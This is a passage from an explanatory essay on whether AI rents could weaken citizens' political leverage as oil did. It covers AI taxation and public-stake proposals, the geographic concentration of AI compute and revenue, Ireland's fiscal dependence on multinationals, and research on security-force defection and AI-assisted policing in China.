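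In the simplest version of the model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually estimated at about 4 per cent. How fast AI capital grows makes no difference. If people are less willing to wait for higher consumption later, and AI capital would grow by 20 per cent a year without the tax, the best rate rises to about 11 per cent.

By this point, government revenue would depend on neither the work nor the spending of ordinary citizens. Korinek and Lockwood assume a government that wants to do its best for people, whereas the intelligence curse concerns whether it would still have a reason to. Irwin and colleagues want governments to introduce taxes on AI use before they lose that reason. Early legislation could secure the revenue, but a later government could still spend it differently. That government might also struggle to collect the taxes once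 AI owners controlled most of the economy.

### Proposals for a public stake

Korinek and Lockwood also suggest that governments could acquire shares in AI companies early. The shares would pay little if AI disappointed, but governments could then still tax workers' wages. If AI replaced most workers, the shares would probably become very valuable just as revenue from labour taxes fell.

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026, would go furthest. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI models, data centres, chips or advanced robotics. Each would have to give a public fund enough new shares, free of charge, for the fund to own half of the company. Companies with other lines of business would first have to split off their AI operations. Sanders argues that the public should own part of AI because its value comes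 from books, songs, computer code and other work by millions of people.

Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The bill sets the yearly payout at 5 per cent of the fund's value, which would be $350 billion. That is about 7 per cent of federal revenue, so even this plan would not make the United States a rentier state at present.

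The payments could also vary widely. Sanders's bill lists the dividends from Alaska's oil fund, which fell from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, doubts that the fund could pay $350 billion without selling shares, because technology companies usually reinvest their profits. Even if Nvidia paid out all of its net profit, at its current rate of about $261 billion a year, the fund's half would be $131 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI have been losing money. Selling shares would raise cash but give up the votes that Sanders wants to use to influence the companies.

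The bill would also make it harder for companies to raise money for data centres, although they could still borrow. Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Investors who put in new money would therefore share the returns equally with a fund that had contributed none of it.

The federal government already owns shares in other companies. In August 2025 it took about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel, mostly by converting subsidies that Congress had approved into shares. The administration argued that taxpayers should get something back for their money. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. According to Cameron, the government now has stakes in as many as thirty companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg 2026) reports that President Trump told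 reporters in June 2026 that making the public partners in AI would be "a beautiful thing". Asked in October about a stake in AI companies, he said only that he might do it.

OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in the growth AI produces. The argument for it, given in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, is that if machines create more of the wealth and labour less, most income will go to whoever owns the machines, so more people need to own them. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Cameron cites press reports that OpenAI later suggested that it and other AI companies each give the government 5 per cent of their shares, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, privately rejected the idea.

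A 5 per cent stake would be far smaller than the one Sanders wants. By his office's valuation of the same companies, it would be worth $700 billion, and paying out 5 per cent of that each year would give each person about $100. People would have some share in the industry's success, but the payment would not replace a lost wage.

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic want the government as a shareholder as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government with billions of dollars in AI shares would lose money if it regulated the companies strictly or let them fail. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, makes a similar objection from the right. Sanders's bill forbids the fund from rescuing a failing company, but Congress could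 still pay for a rescue with other money.

### Whether public ownership would repeat the oil states' experience

Oil seems to have begun protecting autocrats in the 1970s, when their governments took over the rents. A large public stake in AI would move the United States in the same direction. If the government owned half the shares, it would come to depend on AI when rents were only about a third as large as they would have to be under the present tax alone.

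Control over spending would matter as much as ownership of the shares. Under Sanders's bill, Congress would have to approve each year's spending, so a president could not simply take the money, as many oil rulers could. A separate seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose directors. The president would appoint its members with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the leaders of the two houses of Congress. No more than four members could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss a member only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. But if one party held the presidency and led both houses, its leaders would draw up every list.

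Norway's oil fund has much less power over companies than Sanders's fund would. It invests only abroad and cannot hold more than 10 per cent of a company's voting shares, so Norwegian politicians can do little to run businesses at home through it. Sanders's fund would own half of some of the most important companies in America, and the bill would require the fund's directors to promote goals such as workers' welfare and public safety even when this cost the company money.

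Sanders sees this control as the purpose of the fund because he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) also defends public stakes for their "civic dividends". But a future government would inherit the same control and could use it for something else. The companies hold private information about a large part of the population and sell tools that could help a government monitor the rest of the population.

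A fund without voting rights would avoid some of this danger. If it paid dividends directly to citizens under a fixed rule, as Alaska's fund did for many years, politicians would also have less money to hand out as favours. Citizens would still need courts and elections to defend the rule, which can be hard even in a democracy. Alaska's politicians have repeatedly paid smaller dividends than the old formula would have required.

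### What a private owner can refuse

Private ownership left Anthropic able to refuse the US government in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. Anthropic had been supplying its Claude models to the Pentagon under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, wanted the models to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

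On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would name it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic provide its models without the restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

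Losing the Pentagon as a customer would not have hurt Anthropic much. Its agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or up to $100 million a year, which is about 0.1 per cent of the company's annual revenue at its October pace. The ban on contractors was far more dangerous, because many large companies do some defence work. A government can therefore put heavy pressure on an AI company even if it doesn't own the company or buy much from it.

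The courts have disagreed about how far the government may go. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The judge found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, and that Anthropic could not access its models once they were running in a national security system. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

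On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive.

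There is also a democratic argument for the government's position. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the armed forces depend on. Voters elect the president and Congress but have no say in Anthropic's terms of use. This argument is weaker where the law lags behind the technology. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, so a use could be lawful only because Congress had never considered it.

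The dispute matters for political voice because one of the two uses Anthropic refused was mass surveillance. A government-owned company could hardly have refused to supply the government, much less sued it. But Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. One company's refusal protects citizens only if its competitors also refuse or Congress makes the restriction law.

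### What private owners can buy

Private owners can also spend their income on politics, as Israel's gas companies did. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, raised about $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 elections. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta prepared to spend $65 million on state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger AI rules.

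These sums add up to $210 million, about seven hours of Nvidia's recent net profit. Nvidia did not provide the money, but the comparison illustrates how small a share of an AI rent could pay for a large political campaign. The amount spent is poor evidence of influence, since candidates with rich backers can lose and voters may resent the money. Lobbying and hiring former officials may matter more, because these activities get less public attention.

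AI owners also disagree with one another. Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future paid for opposing campaigns, so candidates who wanted stricter rules had some rich supporters as well as rich opponents. This rivalry is likely to help voters less on questions where the owners share an interest, such as how heavily to tax AI profits. OpenAI's policy paper does call for corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder, but a company that is losing money would owe little under such a tax for now.

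## Location data: which countries have AI income and which do not

The American government could collect far more from AI than it does now, because most of the companies that earn income from AI are American. Most other governments do not have that option. Their citizens may buy AI and lose jobs to it while the income goes to shareholders and tax offices in another country.

### Where the chips and companies are

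Taiwanese factories package nearly all advanced AI chips, so customs records give a fair idea of where the chips go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses them to estimate that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, puts the American share of new compute at 78 per cent for the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models. Smuggling makes its position harder to measure. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in roughly a third of China's compute by the end of 2025.

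Oil is much more widely spread than AI compute, and no oil state has ever had a share of the world's oil as large as the American share of AI compute. Venezuela has the largest proven reserves, with less than a fifth of the world total, and the top four countries hold a little over half. Saudi Arabia, the largest exporter, supplied about 15 per cent of the world's crude exports in 2023.

AI revenue is also concentrated in the United States. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Chip production is the main exception to American dominance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, including those Nvidia designs and sells.

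The pattern may change only slowly. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 China will own about 15 per cent of the world's compute, Europe 5 per cent, and all other countries except the United States 11 per cent. American owners would hold the remaining 69 per cent.

### Host, owner and tax collector

Suppose a British company pays an American AI company to use a model that runs in a Norwegian data centre. The chips may belong to a third company, since most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The British company's contract may be with the AI company's Irish subsidiary. Norway then earns something from selling electricity, but the profit from the model is taxable in Ireland or the United States. Britain may collect almost no tax.

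Figures on AI and geography often confuse where compute is with who owns it. The 72 per cent above describes where it is. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, but some of it is in other countries. The similarity between the two percentages is a coincidence. The number of data centres is a less useful measure because they differ enormously in size. The United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the AI computing capacity of SpaceX's largest one in Tennessee.

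*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) records where suppliers are headquartered separately from where they operate. It divides the supply chain into 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data-centre capacity. Swiss companies supply nine of these, but only one from within Switzerland. Companies operating in Vietnam supply four, including chip assembly and testing, but Vietnamese companies supply only one. These counts do not measure income, and hosting a company's headquarters does not give a government control over the company. But a country like Vietnam could have many AI-related jobs and still receive little of the rent.

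### What can move and what cannot

An oil company can take its money elsewhere before it drills but not after it has paid for the wells, so a host government can offer good terms at first and raise taxes later. Political scientists call this the obsolescing bargain. It helps explain why oil exporters could take so much of the rent in the 1970s, and why Norway can tax oil profits at 78 per cent.

A country that hosts a data centre gains less from this shift. The building stays where it is, but the most advanced chips are out of date within two or three years, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026). The owner therefore has to decide every few years whether to invest there again. A government that raised taxes sharply might keep the building but lose the next set of chips. The profit on the model would be even harder to tax, because a company can move it abroad by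 charging its local subsidiary a licence fee.

AI is not completely mobile, though. Data centres need huge amounts of reliable electricity, and Leicht points out in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that American developers are running short of sites and turbines at home. A country with spare power therefore has something to offer. Chip factories are harder to replace. TSMC's are mostly in Taiwan, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the fast memory they need. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea can probably tax their part of the AI rent more easily than a country that only hosts data centres.

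American export controls also limit where companies can build by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These restrictions are one reason Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. American law also applies to American companies abroad, and the CLOUD Act can require them to hand over data they store there. An American AI company can therefore move profits to Ireland much more easily than it can escape American law. Both facts favour the United States over other hosts, although moving profits abroad reduces its tax revenue.

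### Ireland's dependence on a few companies

Ireland is an example of a democracy that receives mobile profits, which companies can shift between countries. Its low corporate tax rate attracted American technology and drug companies, which book profits there from sales in many other countries. In November 2026 it collected a record €10.8 billion in corporation tax. The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) attributes this to unexpectedly high technology earnings and a new top-up tax, which raises the rate for large multinationals from 12.5 to 15 per cent. November is usually the biggest month for this tax, so the figure isn't typical of other months.

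Three corporate groups paid 43 per cent of Ireland's corporation tax in 2025, according to *Fiscal warning* (Turner, 2026). Multinationals in three sectors account for almost €3 in every €10 of the state's tax and social insurance (The Irish Times, *Ireland’s reliance on multinationals extends ‘far beyond’ corporation tax, warns watchdog*, 2026). This is about the same as oil's share of Norway's budget, the level at which Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to begin. But the Irish figure includes social insurance, which workers and their employers pay on wages, so part of it depends on people having jobs. The corporate profit also doesn't all come from technology, let alone from AI.

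Without the windfall, Ireland's government would be running a deficit of €11 billion, according to Department of Finance estimates cited in The Irish Times' *Ireland’s economy increasingly built on shaky foundations* (2026). The article also describes politicians as increasingly "emboldened" to spend the money. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, an independent budget watchdog, calculates that net spending has grown by an average of 10 per cent a year since 2022. It calls this "Jenga budgeting" (The Irish Times, *Ifac accuses Government of ‘Jenga budgeting’ with spending increases*, 2026), after the game in which players build a tower higher by pulling blocks out of its base.

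The council's chairman, Seamus Coffey, made a similar complaint to a parliamentary committee in June. The Irish Times' *‘Clear echoes’ of Celtic Tiger in Government’s reliance on corporation tax* (2026) reports that he compared the present with 2006, when the state also relied heavily on one sector, property. The collapse of that sector two years later ruined the public finances. A fall in AI spending could do similar damage if it hit the profits of the same few companies.

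Signs that Irish politicians have become less accountable are harder to find. The watchdog criticises the government in public and in parliament, newspapers report it, and elections are competitive. The two main governing parties did return to office in 2024, when voters in many countries voted out their governments. Spare money may have helped them, as it helped mayors in Brazil, but one election is weak evidence. In 2025 voters elected a president whom neither party supported, though the post is largely ceremonial.

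The Irish government has been protective of its large taxpayers. When the European Commission ordered Apple to pay Ireland €13 billion in back taxes in 2016, the government fought the order alongside Apple until they lost in 2024. Bates and Lien's model would predict this, because the government had good reason to please companies that could book their profits elsewhere. Still, most Irish adults work and pay tax, and receipts from income tax and VAT are also strong. Ireland's experience suggests that a democracy can depend on a few foreign companies without quickly becoming less democratic, but it isn't evidence about what would happen if the budget also stopped depending on people's work.

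### Countries that would pay the rent

Most countries have neither America's AI companies nor Ireland's tax receipts. Suppose a British firm replaces an employee who costs £60,000 a year with an American AI service that costs £10,000. Across the OECD, taxes take about a third of the cost of employing someone, so the government loses roughly £20,000. If the firm keeps the £50,000 saving as profit, corporation tax at 25 per cent recovers £12,500, leaving the government about £7,500 worse off before it pays any unemployment benefit. If competition forces the firm to cut its prices instead, corporation tax recovers nothing, although customers will pay some VAT when they spend what they have saved.

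The £10,000 goes abroad, and the firm deducts it from its taxable profit. Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, simulated an economy in this position. His model has 2,000 households and a government and runs for 600 periods. Robots eventually take over about 95 per cent of routine tasks, and AI about 99 per cent of cognitive ones. A foreign company owns the AI and charges a licence fee equal to a quarter of the cognitive sector's output. That sector produces slightly more than half of the economy's output, so the fee comes to 13.1 per cent of total output.

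The 13.1 per cent figure therefore follows almost directly from the fee that Wossnig assumed. He based it on research into how far above cost large American companies in general can set their prices, because leading AI developers were still losing money. The simulation is more useful for comparing taxes than for predicting the size of the rent.

| Policy in the host country | Revenue, share of output | Share of the country's capital in foreign hands at the end |
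|---|---|---|
| No special taxes | 0.0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees going abroad, paid out to citizens | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy, with data centres at home | 5.2% | 48% |

Ordinary corporation tax collects almost nothing, because the foreign owner's fee is deductible and competition has removed most other profit. The robot tax is easy to collect but does not fall on the rent. Even the last package raises only 40 per cent as much as the foreign owner charges, and part of that comes from the robot tax. That is poor compared with Norway's 78 per cent tax on oil profits.

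Some of these taxes would also be hard to introduce. Tax treaties usually cap taxes on cross-border fees well below 30 per cent, and a 10 per cent tax would raise only about 1.3 per cent of output. Britain's levy on digital revenue is 2 per cent, and such levies have already angered the United States.

The owner can avoid the AI levy by moving profit abroad but not by moving servers, because Wossnig designed the levy to apply wherever the servers are. In a version with heavier taxes, the host's revenue fell from 7.6 to 5.3 per cent of output when the owner could easily book the rent in another country. When the owner also responded to taxes by supplying less AI, revenue still rose with the tax rate, but output fell to 78 per cent of its untaxed level.

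The ownership figures come from the basic model, which makes the unusual assumption that there is no trade in goods, so the foreign company can only spend its rent on the host country's assets. When Wossnig let the company take all its rent home as goods, it ended up owning none of the country's capital, but output was 25 to 30 per cent lower because less money went into local investment. Real countries would probably fall between these extremes. The rent could also be larger. It approached half of output when he assumed that AI companies gained pricing power and replaced whole firms.

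A government in this position would still have to tax its citizens' spending, homes and remaining wages, unlike a rentier state, which can live on its rents. People might keep some of their bargaining power as taxpayers, but there would be much less money to bargain over. If richer countries offered support, the government might come to depend on aid, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith class with oil as a free resource. Unlike oil revenue, aid could end whenever politicians in another country chose to stop it.

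### Whether access to AI would be enough

Leicht thinks the countries without a leading AI developer, 193 by his count, have more to fear from AI than the Americans who worry about a permanent underclass. Workers in those countries cannot vote for a government that taxes or restrains the AI companies, as Americans can, and their governments may not even be able to buy the best models. He expects the United States to serve its own customers first because it fears misuse, is short of compute, and wants to stop rivals from copying models by training on their outputs.

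This fear briefly came true in June 2026. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) recounts how Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the American government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, the more limited public version. The government also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions.

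Leicht expects people on what he calls the permanent periphery to go on getting richer and healthier at roughly the pace of recent history, while the countries that built AI advance much faster. Exports such as Japanese machines or Milanese suits would be worth a shrinking share of world output. Citizens could still vote out their own government, but that government would have little influence on the decisions that mattered most to them. In an oil state, by contrast, the people who control the rent are at least in the same country as the citizens.

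He warns most strongly against trying to escape by building a protected national AI industry. Firms that had to use worse or more expensive AI would become less competitive and need protection themselves, until protection covered much of the economy. He would rather countries offer land, electricity or money for American data centres in return for guaranteed access, or specialise in something AI developers cannot do without.

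Winter-Levy and his colleagues are less sure what the future will look like. They describe four scenarios, which differ in how fast the best AI improves and how far it stays ahead of open or cheap alternatives. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has the means and a motive to restrict access. A country's best protection there is a place in the supply chain that gives it leverage. The other scenarios are "Adopt for Advantage", "Transform or Die" and "Tiered Access". Supply-chain leverage is useful in almost every scenario, whereas money spent on a national model could be wasted in some.

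The case for wide access is that AI companies want foreign customers and anyone can download open-weight models. It depends on those models staying close behind closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. A delay of that length would hardly matter for most office work, but Leicht argues that it matters a great deal where AIs compete directly, as in hacking and financial trading.

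Japan and Germany are an encouraging precedent for countries that import AI. They became rich while importing nearly all their oil, because what they produced with it was worth far more than what they paid. But AI can replace workers in the countries that buy it, which oil usually did not. In the British example, the country sends £10,000 a year abroad for the same service the dismissed employee used to provide. It is poorer by that amount if she never works again, but gains if she finds other work worth more than £10,000.

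Competition would reduce the bill. In Wossnig's simulation, enough competition eliminated the foreign rent and stopped the foreign company from buying up the country's assets. But it also left the government no rent to tax and barely changed workers' share of income. Wide access would therefore protect living standards better than it would protect public revenue.

### Sovereign oil and sovereign AI

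Many governments are trying to reduce their dependence by buying "sovereign AI", which usually means data centres, cloud services or models that run within their borders. Nvidia has promoted the idea since at least 2023, and OpenAI has offered countries their own projects since 2025. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares these deals with the agreements Western oil companies made in the Middle East.

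Aramco was an American company when it began producing oil in Saudi Arabia, and it presented itself as a partner helping the king build a modern nation. Nvidia now uses similar language about partnership and national leadership. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company calculated the government's royalties with complicated formulas, which helped keep disputes about money and control within terms the company had set. New contracts in the 1970s gave producing countries more formal authority, but some of them could not examine the companies' operations closely enough to use it.

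A government that buys a sovereign data centre could face the same problem. It may own the building and keep its citizens' data inside the country while a foreign company supplies the chips, writes the software and trains the engineers. That company may also be able to switch off the service. Yew and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much technology and knowledge a deal transfers. A useful test would be whether local staff could keep the system running if the supplier left.

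They also acknowledge that oil companies came to buy something the host country had, whereas AI companies mostly come to sell. That gives a government more freedom to choose another supplier at the start, but less to bargain with later. Oil exporters eventually gained control because the companies needed their oil and the exporters acted together. Countries that host data centres would find it harder to do the same, since many others can offer land and electricity.

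## Studies of soldiers, police and officials: whether rulers still need people

A ruler with enough oil income doesn't need his citizens' taxes, but he still needs people to guard his palace, break up protests and run his ministries, and those people can refuse. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove this limit on rulers' power.

### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler needs an army strong enough to defeat rebels, but an army that strong could also overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that it is less severe than it looks, because officers who seize power also inherit the old ruler's enemies. The stronger those enemies are, the less attractive a coup becomes, so a serious threat can make an army more loyal.

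Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, objects that soldiers can be disloyal without staging a coup, by staying in their barracks during mass protests. A competent army often survives a change of government intact, so its officers may see little reason to fight for the ruler. Paine concludes that such an army will reliably defend a ruler only against a radical movement that threatens the whole elite. The Marxist rebels in Oman probably posed that kind of threat.

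Oil does not remove this problem and may make it worse, because the wells will keep producing under the next government, which will be able to pay its soldiers just as well. A ruler can spend oil money on higher salaries and rival security agencies, but he still has to worry about what their members will do when he needs them.

### Egypt, Tunisia and Bahrain in 2011

*The Role of the Military* (Barany, 2011) compares six Arab countries where uprisings in 2011 led to heavy bloodshed. All six rulers ordered their forces to suppress the protests, but some of the forces did not obey.

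Tunisia's president, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, had kept his army small and poor, and relied on a much larger police force. In Barany's account, the army's chief of staff refused an order to support the police and placed his troops between them and the protesters. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Amy Austin Holmes and Kevin Koehler argue instead that the army largely followed orders, including orders to use limited force, and that the police mutinied. On either account, Ben Ali fled because some of the armed men he relied on had stopped obeying him.

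Egypt's army had more to protect. It controlled a large economic empire, and its senior officers regularly moved into lucrative careers when they retired, according to MERIP's *Why the Egyptian Army Didn’t Shoot* (2013). The generals could keep all of this without President Hosni Mubarak, which is the situation Paine describes. They hedged for more than two weeks, then pushed him out. Barany thinks many conscripts would have refused to fire on the crowds anyway, because they had so many ties to the rest of society.

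In Holmes and Koehler's view, the generals dropped Mubarak to save the regime rather than defect from it, and they went on protecting him and his family. The army overthrew his elected successor in 2013, whereas Tunisia had about a decade of democracy. So a refusal to defend the ruler can bring him down without giving citizens lasting power, and people who worry about losing this check should not overrate what it has achieved.

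Libya shows that oil money can fail to buy soldiers' loyalty. Muammar Qadhafi had neglected the regular army, whose officers had tried to remove him four times, and favored special units under his relatives. When the 2011 uprising began, he handed out cash, purged hesitant commanders and held other commanders' families hostage. Army and air force units in the east still defected almost completely. The forces that stayed loyal kept him in power until August, despite NATO bombing.

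Bahrain's Sunni ruling family, by contrast, had for years kept the Shia majority out of the security forces and recruited Sunnis from Pakistan, Yemen, Jordan and Syria. Vittori (2019), in *Bahrain's Fragility and Security Sector Procurement*, cites a leaked 2009 list of more than 1,000 security employees, of whom 64 per cent were not citizens and only 4 per cent were Shia. In 2011 a pro-government news outlet put the foreign share of the Interior Ministry at about 40 per cent. The Express Tribune (2011) reported opposition activists' estimate that foreigners made up as much as half of the country's roughly 20,000 security personnel. These figures cover different organisations and come from sources with opposing interests, but they all indicate a force with unusually weak ties to the people it policed.

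More than 100,000 people joined the protests that began in Bahrain in February 2011, when the country had a population of about 1.2 million. A month later, around 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 Emirati police officers arrived to support the government. The government declared martial law, destroyed the protest camps and even arrested doctors who had treated the wounded.

It is hard to tell how much the foreigners mattered. Bahrain's own soldiers were also Sunni, and Barany thinks this explains why they were so quick to defend a Sunni monarchy against a mostly Shia revolt. But the government evidently found its foreign recruits useful. According to the NUS Middle East Institute (2018), it looked for more of them after the uprising, partly because loyal and willing locals were hard to find.

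Bahrain is the closest thing to a precedent for automated police, because oil money let its ruler replace citizens with foreigners who had no relatives among the protesters. This works best in small, rich countries. Bahrain could recruit perhaps 10,000 foreigners, but Egypt's police and security apparatus may have employed as many as 1.4 million people, and no country could hire that many abroad. Machines might remove that limit. The Bahraini monarchy also became dependent on Saudi Arabia instead of its own citizens, relying on it for troops and, a few years later, for part of a $10 billion bailout.

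### The rise and end of mass armies

Large armies of ordinary citizens are fairly recent. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, 2014) studies thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. It attributes the growth of armies in the nineteenth century mainly to railways, which could carry and supply far more soldiers than roads could. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made huge armies less useful, and governments shrank their armies.

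When states relied on mass armies, ordinary people had bargaining power. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage argue that governments taxed the rich heavily during and after the world wars because voters thought it unfair to conscript poor men while wealthy families profited. Top tax rates have since fallen substantially.

Democracy and most of the welfare state outlived the mass army, which counts against the idea that people lose their political voice as soon as a government can fight without them. But governments still needed citizens as workers and taxpayers, and they still needed people to serve in their police forces and smaller armies. Labour-replacing AI could quickly weaken all of these forms of dependence.

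### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on whether AI already helps a government control its citizens comes from *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They used a global database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched a Finance Ministry database of almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for contracts with 7,837 Chinese companies working on facial recognition, and found 28,023 purchases by police and other public security agencies. In one of these, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

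When unrest in a prefecture (a district usually centred on a large city) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 of a contract. Purchases had risen only slightly just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. If a city buys facial recognition after a riot and the next few months are quiet, the system may have deterred people, or their anger may have passed. Places that expect trouble also buy more, so a system that reduces unrest could appear to have no effect.

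Beraja and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by using the weather. On days when there was unrest somewhere in China, local weather helped to predict whether a particular prefecture would also have unrest. Weather can affect how easily people gather and how easily police move, and severe weather can itself cause hardship and anger. A statistical procedure chose the best predictors from 18 weather measures and their combinations, and thunder on days of unrest elsewhere was one of the strongest. Because officials do not control the weather, it creates differences in the risk of unrest that are unrelated to their plans.

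They then tested whether unrest-prone weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, the equation is

U = a × A + b × W + c × (W × A) + other factors

where U is the amount of unrest, W is how conducive the weather was to it, and A is the AI that the police had bought up to the previous quarter. Each is in standard deviations from its average. The effect of the weather is b + c × A. The estimate of b was 0.92 and that of c was −0.23. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, weather one standard deviation more conducive to unrest therefore raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the same weather raised it by only 0.69, which is a quarter less. The table applies the same calculation to other purchases.

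| What the government had bought | Effect of weather with average purchases | Effect with purchases one standard deviation higher | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 0.92 | 0.69 | −25% |
| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | 0.91 | 0.34 | −62% |
| Police cameras alone | 0.92 | 0.97 | +6%, not significant |
| AI for hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies | 0.94 | 0.89 | −5%, not significant |

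Cameras alone made no clear difference, presumably because somebody still has to search thousands of hours of video for a face. AI purchases by hospitals and schools made no clear difference either, which counts against the possibility that prefectures with a lot of AI were simply richer or better run.

The weather was effectively random, but the amount of AI was not, so prefectures with a lot of police AI might have differed from others in ways the study missed. The researchers checked some possible differences, including past unrest and the career ambitions of local leaders, and found that neither explained the result. The effect was clearest for protests, where it was about a third, but for public demands it was too small to distinguish from zero. The study measured how often unrest occurred, not whether a revolt would have succeeded, so it cannot provide the probability in the revolt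 model for the three invented states.

The study also offers rare evidence about police staffing. A one-standard-deviation increase in an agency's purchases of facial recognition AI was associated with about 6 fewer new officers the following year, compared with an average of 59, and a rise of 4 to 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going into desk jobs. The fall in hiring is only weakly significant, and this comparison does not use the weather method. Slower hiring also does not mean that the police force shrank.

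The move to desk jobs could still affect defection. An officer on patrol may recognise a neighbour in the crowd and let her go, but one who identifies protesters from video files sees much less of the people affected and may never learn what happened to them.

Buying AI for the police also improved China's AI industry. In the two years after a company won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49 per cent. Some of this software was for ordinary commercial customers, and the company became about three times as likely to start exporting. Oil has no equivalent effect, since spending more on police does not give a ruler more oil. Beraja and colleagues do not think that AI is the main reason for China's stability, or that repression is the main reason for its AI industry.

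### Evidence from other studies and later protests

An earlier generation of technology also harmed citizens' living standards, according to Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), which compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems. Local governments with the new systems arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that can identify its most determined opponents no longer has to spend money to win everyone else's goodwill. The Gulf monarchies have kept their welfare systems while becoming more repressive, so this outcome is not inevitable. But Drago and Laine fear it, and in these counties it happened without labour-replacing AI. The counties also spent more on public security, so the technology did not make control cheaper overall.

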